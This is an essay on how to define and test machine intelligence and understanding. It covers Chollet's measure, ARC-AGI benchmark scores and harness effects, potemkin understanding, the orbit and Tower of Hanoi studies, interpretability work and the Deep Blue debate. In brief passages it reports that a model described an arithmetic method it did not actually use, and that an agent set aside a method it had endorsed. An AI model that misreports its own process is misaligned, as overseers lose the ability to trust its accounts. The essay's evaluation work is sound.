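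Suppose the shortest program that plays a new board game at club level is 1,000 bits long. Two systems start with 200 of these bits built in, so P = 0.2 for both. They can learn another 400 from practice games and have to work out the remaining 400 themselves, so GD = 0.4.

The first system learns each lesson the first time and reaches club level after 40 games. By then it has received 400 bits of useful information, so E = 0.4 and its result is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67.

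The other system reaches the same level after 10,000 games. It fails to learn most of the useful information in each game, and that information is counted again the next time it appears. If the total is 5,800 bits, E = 5.8 and the result is 0.4 / (0.2 + 5.8), or about 0.067. The two systems play equally well, but by Chollet's measure the one that needed only 40 games is ten times as intelligent.

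Suppose programmers write all 1,000 bits into a system before it plays any games. It has nothing left to work out, so GD = 0 and it scores zero, however well it plays. It also scores zero if the practice games cover every position that could come up in the test. Block's machine would score zero for its conversations because its programmers supplied all its replies. The two definitions differ most here, since a sufficiently general lookup table would score very high under Legg and Hutter's definition.

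Chollet's definition captures something people have long meant by intelligence. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. But intelligence seems to involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning manifests intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter raise a similar difficulty when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult avoids mistakes the child would make, including in reasoning.

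The better definition depends partly on what we want to predict. A patient choosing a surgeon cares about the surgeon's skill, not how many operations it took to acquire. Someone predicting how a system will handle a task that nobody prepared it for should care more about how efficiently it learns.

### From ARC puzzles to ARC-AGI-3 games

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids made of colored squares, followed by a "before" grid whose "after" the solver must draw. In one puzzle that TechTalks describes, the solver has to notice from the examples that the red object ends up next to the blue box, then do the same with the shapes in new places. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as that objects hold together and can affect one another, and no language or general knowledge. Chollet chose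 these ideas to match what people know innately.

The puzzles are designed to hold P and E roughly constant. Solvers start with similar priors and get only a few examples of each rule to practice on. The test puzzles are secret, so developers cannot program the answers into their systems. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no prior training could solve all of its tasks.

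ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. At each step, the player gets a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colors and a list of allowed actions. The player isn't told what the colors represent, what the actions do or how to win. In the public game LS20, for example, the player moves a block through a maze and has to discover that certain squares change a key, and that the exit opens only when the key matches the pattern shown at the exit.

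The organizers score a game by comparing the number of actions the system used on each level with the number used by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100% means the system finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because each action is a piece of experience. A program that won by trying everything would get a low score.

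### The scores

Systems had largely solved the original ARC puzzles by late 2025, The Decoder reported. On the harder set, Chollet and colleagues found in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored only 3%. Mowshowitz quotes a figure of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores also rose outside the largest companies. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, holds an offline contest for much cheaper systems. Its top score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

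Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, but they depend heavily on the harness:

| Model | Date of report | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
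| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking a game and planning moves.

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contests on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winning system in the ARC-AGI-3 contest reached 72.56%. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones, which neither earlier format was designed to test.

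### Which part of the system earned the score?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's, with the same weights. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result in the standard one. OpenAI's harness also used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on the games Astra solved in both, so memory seems to have mattered more than additional thinking.

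OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Once two settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, it solved all six levels. Without these settings, the model was a little like a person who forgets all their thoughts between moves, except what they wrote down.

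People who play these games remember what they have seen and tried, so the provider's harness gives the fairer comparison between machines and humans. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because it is the same for all of them. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Constantin notes that many reports of Astra's launch, including one on her own site, compared its 99.9% in OpenAI's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. Much of that difference came from the change of harness.

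A harness can also contain human knowledge about how to solve the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness that would fall on the wrong side of this line. It directs a model to play "like physicists" by writing a program that describes how the game works, checking the program against what has happened so far and using it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. The researchers could study those games while they designed the harness, and they reran the games with weaker scores and kept the better result, so the 95.35% is not comparable with results on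 the hidden games. Even so, the model must already have been able to carry out each part of the method, though it apparently didn't organize the work that way on its own.

Chollet's formula accounts for this sort of help. The strategy that Zeng and colleagues wrote into the harness counts as a prior if we are measuring the model and the harness together, and as instruction if we are measuring the model alone. Either way, some of the credit goes to them. The benchmark score doesn't make that adjustment, so Chollet's rule has to exclude such harnesses.

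### What counting actions leaves out

An action count measures experience within a game fairly well, but it leaves out computation. A model can do a lot of reasoning and test many plans before each move without raising the count. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions at higher reasoning efforts in the standard harness, which made the full run cheaper, at about $26,000 at the highest effort compared with $48,000 at a medium one. People can also think before moving, but they don't use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to do it.

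Chollet's formula has no term for computation, and Legg and Hutter's rat example suggests that computation shouldn't matter to intelligence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* nevertheless plots scores against the cost per task and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This mixes efficient use of experience with efficient use of computation. A system might need very little experience but a great deal of electricity, or it might run on a cheap laptop after seeing millions of examples.

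Action counts also leave out what the model learned before the game began. A language model's training text contains descriptions of many games and puzzles, often with their code. Keeping the test games secret prevents the model from memorizing them, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar games. Such training would raise P and lower GD without changing the number of actions in the test. Two models could therefore get the same score even if only one had been trained specifically for this format.

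Several researchers have therefore tested how well a system can do with very little preparation. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model solved 44% of the original public test but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program that searches for the rule that describes the grids most compactly, without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time and $0.000035 per task.

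These systems achieve a lot for the amount of data they use, but efficiency is hard to compare between systems with different skills. Chollet's formula compares systems that reach the same level, and neither of these comes near GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%. Case and Danger's program also needs little data partly because they gave it well-chosen priors, in the form of their own detectors for shapes and patterns. Building in more priors (P) can reduce the experience (E) a system needs without making it any better at learning.

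### Does evolution count as experience?

One might object that if a language model's training counts against it, evolution should count against people. People recognize objects and expect them to persist because their ancestors lived among objects for hundreds of millions of years. A machine has to get the same knowledge from data or its programmers.

Chollet answers by counting what we inherited from evolution, not how long evolution took. Our innate knowledge is part of P, and he chose the ARC puzzles to require little other knowledge. What we inherit is also limited by the size of the human genome. Its roughly 3 billion letters, each one of four, can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The 405 billion parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. Most of either total has nothing to do with ARC, so these figures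 are only upper limits on the relevant priors. Still, the genome is too small for us to have inherited anything like a store of worked examples.

The people who tested the games, however, had spent years handling objects, and many had probably played video games. "No prior training" means they had not practiced these particular tasks. The fair comparison is therefore between an adult with a lifetime of general experience and a model with its general training, each playing a game for the first time. GPT-6 Astra usually learns the game in fewer actions than the typical person.

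If we count from birth for people and from the start of training for models, people look far more efficient, at least with language, as van Duijn and colleagues' comparison of models with children showed. This is compatible with Astra's results, because an inefficient education can still produce a learner who is really fast. So the objection that machines learn inefficiently still applies to how companies make these models, but it is now much weaker when applied to how the models learn a new game.

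The ARC Prize foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Games on a small grid are a narrow sample of human skills. Many other skills, such as repairing a roof or calming an upset child, give slower and less certain feedback. Constantin reports that ARC Prize did not claim that Astra's score amounted to AGI.

### Did the models find the intended rules?

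A system can also draw the right grid for the wrong reason. Beger, Yi, Fu and colleagues, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, studied this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They gave o3 and other models of the time simple ARC-style puzzles, each built around one idea, such as being inside or above something. They asked the models for the rule in words as well as the finished grid.

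Some models were as accurate as people when they received the grids as text. But compared with people's rules, the models' rules relied more often on superficial features that happened to fit the examples, and captured the intended idea much less often. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy dropped sharply. Many of their rules were still right, but the models failed to apply them correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and understated it with images.

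Those models are now well over a year old, and the tests have also changed. A superficial rule that fits three examples has a fair chance of fitting one more grid. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to predict the results of many actions over several levels, so a rule that works only by coincidence is likely to fail eventually. Astra's results are therefore better evidence that it finds the real rules than o3's correct grids were. The logical rules that Astra writes down are further evidence, although a model's account of its method may not match what it does. A more direct check would be to alter a game so that the designers' rule and a plausible shortcut require different moves, and see which one the model makes.

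## How can experiments tell understanding from the appearance of it?

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans usually got the answer right when he could see a questioner who knew it, and usually failed otherwise. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly moved their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement.

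Asking Hans more sums in the usual way would never have revealed this. Pfungst had to change something that would greatly affect Hans's answers only if he was watching the questioner instead of adding. Machines can rely on similar shortcuts. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a program for classifying photographs recognized horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program classified the car as a horse.

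Hans performed well without the competence people credited him with. Firestone was more concerned with the opposite case, in which a creature or machine has the ability but fails anyway. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object that floats in midair than at one that rests on something. They drop toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

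Sometimes removing the obstacle makes no difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language than their failure to speak.

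### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people rely on the assumption that people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways, so a few questions are enough to test understanding. Someone who can define a haiku can very probably recognize one, and someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades.

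The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

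- Classification: it had to judge whether an example fitted the concept. The models were wrong about 28% of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time.
- Generation: it had to produce an example that met certain constraints. The models failed 40% of the time.
- Editing: it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models again failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

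*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't test people on the same tasks. The lack of a human comparison is a serious gap, because the researchers' argument depends on people not failing in this way. The critique is less fair when it halves all three error rates to undo a rescaling, because the researchers had rescaled only the classification rate, which they reported as 0.55 on a scale where random guessing would score 1.

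A second experiment depends less on a comparison with people. The researchers asked each model for an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its example fitted. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, so it can't simply have had a consistent but mistaken idea of the concepts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time. But when the models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini was still wrong about a third of the time.

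These models are all old now, and nobody seems to have published the same test on 2026 models. Related experiments suggest that the gap between knowing something and applying it has narrowed. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested agents in the video game Minecraft and found that the gap in applying knowledge was "rapidly shrinking for frontier models", which now had more trouble identifying what they needed to find out.

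*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) compared what Claude Opus 5.5 planned to do in simulated laboratories with what it did. Decisions the model had stated in full beforehand earned 87% of the possible marks, and those missing from its plan still earned 62%. The model often did the right thing without having stated it first, which is the reverse of a potemkin. It lost marks on 11 of the decisions it had stated in full. It carried out nine of these as planned and went wrong later, when it interpreted or reported its results.

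A good final score can also hide a failure to apply knowledge. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 found the published study it needed, described its method correctly and called it replicable. The model then used its own method instead, and got full marks because its conclusion happened to point in the right direction. Smaller models do something similar in logic problems. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026), two mid-sized versions of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28% and 26% on a measure of how often a model gives the right answer without valid reasoning. The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 did much better.

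### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A language model may have read thousands of definitions of a haiku, so it is hard to know whether a correct definition shows understanding. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this problem by training a model only on orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would go next. The model was tiny by current standards, with 109 million parameters, but it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

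Johannes Kepler could also predict the planets very accurately, using ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

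To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. A model that already relied on masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn this. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's answers for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three did not include distance. When the researchers repeated the test on a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

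The five formulas are better evidence that the model had no general law of force than that it had five strange ones, because a program that searches for formulas will return one even if the numbers follow no law. Kepler would have failed this test too, since he knew that planets move in ellipses but not what makes them do so. A model that had learned his ellipses would still understand something true about orbits.

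The failure also depended on details of the design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the original model and found that it had only a rough map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it never fully did. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The model couldn't work out a force that depends on distance because it couldn't measure distances accurately.

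Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model ordinary continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions it could see. When the model could see many past positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could see very few, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces, because over a short interval a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous ones. This shows that transformers can learn forces from orbits, and that nobody could have told from the original model's near-perfect predictions that it hadn't learned them. It doesn't show that a model would discover an unknown law, because the researchers knew which law they were hoping for when they chose the changes.

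### Long puzzles and output limits

The best-known dispute about failure concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple. They gave reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number. Many people took this as proof that the models were not really reasoning.

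*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the models had failed because they ran out of space to answer, not because they lacked ability. At five tokens a move, listing every move for the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 164,000 tokens, more than most models of the time could write in one answer. When asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The paper describes these tests as preliminary.

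The reply's argument is strong for fifteen disks but weaker for eight, where the models began to fail. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves, which take little more than a thousand tokens to list. Slips could explain some of these failures, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 77% chance of completing 255 moves without an error. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly would probably slip too. Writing the program is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and many textbooks include the solution.

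*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested the explanation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, which suggests that output limits were only part of the cause. The result was different for another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. Some of the larger versions had no solution, and when the researchers used only solvable versions, Gemini could solve very large ones.

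Each side was therefore right about part of the evidence. The dispute concerned models from the first half of 2025, and models' limits have changed a great deal since. A current model working as an agent can write the program, run it and check the moves. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, whether this counts as the model's own ability depends on whether the harness is part of the system.

### Easy questions and unreliable answers

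Models that prove hard theorems still sometimes fail at things that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often, using 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants.

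The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated a stricter score that requires a model to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest result, 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

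The stricter score is less damning than it sounds. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Most of the fall to 86% could therefore come from occasional errors that the single-try score already counts. The researchers also kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selection makes the exam good at finding weaknesses but unable to measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

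Whether unreliability counts against understanding depends on the pattern of errors. A person who understands addition still gets a sum wrong now and then, and we put this down to inattention because the errors are scattered and the person can usually correct them. The five best models look similar, since they succeeded in every family when given several tries. That suggests they had the ability but did not always use it, although a model can also get the number of mugs right by luck. Misreading a photograph is a different kind of failure, since a nearsighted student who misreads the blackboard may still understand the lesson.

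We also need to know how reliable people are. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, the score for ordinary people is 83.7%, based on only nine participants. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that claim.

Errors that follow a pattern are more serious, especially if they appear when only the wording of a problem changes. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave models the same problems in formal notation and in scientific language. Claude Opus 4.8 solved every formal version, but its success depended on the wording, and the effect was larger for the three Claude models than for the three GPT models. If understanding means being able to apply what one grasps to new cases, this is a failure of understanding and not just a slip.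 The failure might still be narrow, because a model may know how to solve a problem but not recognize it in biological terms, as often happens to students when an equation first appears in a word problem.

Models seem to be getting less inconsistent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compared reasoning models with other models on questions about what people know and believe. The reasoning models' lead was largest on a benchmark that gives credit only if a model gets every question of a type right.

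All this matters less to someone who wants to use a model. A pilot would not want an autopilot that fails on 3% of landings, whatever the reason. But reliability and understanding are separate properties. A pocket calculator is far more reliable at arithmetic than any mathematician, even though it doesn't understand arithmetic.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look inside a model for the process that produced an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", which it later used as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had chosen its rhyme in advance and built the line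 toward it, even though it produces one word at a time.

The same researchers looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. That method is valid arithmetic, but it isn't the one the model had used. This is a good reason not to judge a model's process by the model's own description of it.

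Internal evidence can also distinguish two failures that look the same in a model's answers. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (2026) tested eight models on choosing between a correct rule of Islamic finance and a stereotype. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it favors at each one. In six of the models, the correct answer led in the earlier layers, but the stereotype overtook it later. In the other two, both from the Gemma-3 family, the correct answer never led. It seems that the first six had the knowledge but failed to use it, while the two Gemma models lacked it. However, a model does not give its answer from its early layers, so a lead there may mean less than a person's unspoken knowledge would.

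It is harder to show that a model has an internal picture of the world. Much of this research uses the board game Othello. Researchers train a model on lists of moves, without showing it a board. They then test whether a simple program, called a probe, can read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. It often can, but this doesn't prove that the model uses those positions to choose its moves.

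Vafa and colleagues therefore tested what Othello models do when they learn something new. The models nearly always made legal moves, but they made little use of the board when trained on new tasks about it. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong but the list of legal moves exactly right. It had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

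Experiments that change a model's internal activity, like the one with the rabbit, are more convincing than probes because they show that the activity affects what the model does. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was small even at the time. None of these methods can show how much planning, or how complete a picture of a board, amounts to understanding. People who deny that a chess program understands chess already know that it plans many moves ahead.

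### Human-centered bias and fair comparisons

Experimenters can also be unfair to machines when they misjudge people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring a machine or an animal against an inflated picture of what humans can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have examined machines' performance very skeptically but have paid little attention to the human performance they compare it with. The claim that anyone who can define a concept can also use it may reflect this bias, since Mancoridis and colleagues did not test it on people.

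*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two further mistakes. Auxiliary oversight is failing to notice that something incidental, such as a limit on answer length, has stopped a model from showing what it can do. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently. Someone who said that Claude 3.5 Haiku could not really add because it did not carry the one would be making this mistake. But some objections to process are fair. Hans's method, for example, was not arithmetic, because it would have failed with any questioner who did not know the answer. A fair critic of an unfamiliar process should be able to say where it will fail.

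Firestone gives examples of how fairer conditions can change a result. Image classifiers confidently give some patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they have to choose from a fixed list. People given a similar choice tended to pick the same labels as the machine. In another case, people could recognize an object from a small piece of a picture, but their accuracy dropped suddenly if the piece got any smaller. Machines showed no such drop until researchers tested them on pieces chosen to suit machines, as the original pieces had been chosen to suit people.

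Even a careful comparison can mislead. Firestone's main example of a deep difference was that nine image networks did hardly better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Some researchers thought such networks lacked feedback, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. A year later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for such tasks.

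A few rules for fair tests follow from these cases:

- Change something that would defeat a shortcut but would not trouble a system with the real ability, as Pfungst did by using questioners who did not know the answer.
- Before treating a failure as a lack of ability, remove obstacles such as short output limits, blurred images and puzzles with no solution.
- Give people the same questions under the same conditions, and report how often they fail.
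- Repeat each question and vary its wording, so that scattered slips can be told apart from errors with a pattern.
- Check the method as well as the answer, and don't rely on the system's own account of it.
- Name the model and the date, and repeat the test on newer models before drawing conclusions about machines in general.

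## Why has the bar kept rising, and when is raising it justified?

Even a fair test settles little if people stop accepting it as evidence of intelligence as soon as a machine passes. Chess is the best-documented case of this pattern, called the AI effect. For decades people treated chess as a sign of thought, and some said in advance what a winning machine would prove. When a machine beat the world champion in 1997, many commentators quickly denied that it was intelligent.

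### Predictions about chess

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that solving computer chess would force people "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to restrict their concept of thinking further. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon leaned toward the first option, writing in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

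Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. It took four decades, and he was also wrong about the method. He admitted in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* that he had expected success to come from selectivity, meaning a sense of where to look, and had not understood how much brute-force calculation would contribute.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, as Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, reasoned similarly in 1989. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes him as saying that a computer able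 to beat the champion could also "write the best plays" and know everything about history, literature and people. He considered that impossible.

Both men assumed that nothing could play championship chess without having many other abilities. Events could prove this wrong, and they did.

### How Deep Blue searched

IBM's Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought, a machine that graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, explain the basic method:

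1. Generate: list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a certain depth.
2. Evaluate: score each position at the end of these lines by counting the pieces and by weighing features such as pawn structure and control of the center.
3. Work backward: assume that each player picks the best available move, and use the scores to find the best first move.
4. Prune: skip any line that cannot change the choice.
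5. Extend: search further where a player has only one good reply, or where the line stops in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Otherwise the computer might think it had won a knight that it was about to lose.

A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each turn by either player multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six with pruning. Hoekenga reports that Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That is enough to look 13 turns ahead with pruning (6¹³ ≈ 13 billion) but only six without it (38⁶ ≈ 3 billion).

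Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human champion's speed at two positions a second. People make up for this slow speed with knowledge. In 1938 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters examined better possibilities than the players just below them, but not more of them.

Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, and that year he described one of its pawn moves as "extremely human" in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. He lost the rematch in May 1997. In the second game he offered a pawn, expecting the computer to take it, but Deep Blue continued its attack. Kasparov was so shaken that he resigned a game he could have drawn, and he later hinted that a person had interfered. He had inferred strategy from the computer's moves. That inference works with human opponents because they have no other way to find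 such moves, but a machine that searches far enough ahead can find some of them by calculation.

### Did Deep Blue think?

Deep Blue changed Hofstadter's opinion of chess more than his opinion of machines. "I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter after the 1996 match, and said he now realized it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he thought a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

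The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same image to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter and McDermott largely agreed about what the machine did, but they disagreed about whether "thinking" names a result, as "flying" does, or one way of achieving it, as "flapping" does.

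McDermott called Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent, because it could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it had no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that are not intelligent themselves. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. We call this insight because the right position just occurs to her, but we would call the same process blind in a computer because we would see it go through all 10,000.

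This is a good answer to the charge of blindness, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue was thinking, since a toaster is also made of unintelligent parts.

John Searle dismissed Deep Blue's match against Kasparov for two reasons. The first was that chess is mathematically trivial, because every position has an optimal move. But neither Deep Blue nor Kasparov could calculate those moves. Hsu and colleagues put the number of possible chess games at 10¹²⁰, so the machine, like Kasparov, had to judge positions without seeing how the game would end. Searle's second reason was that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had been arguing against machine understanding since 1980 and had never accepted chess as the bar, so he did not raise his bar because of Deep Blue.

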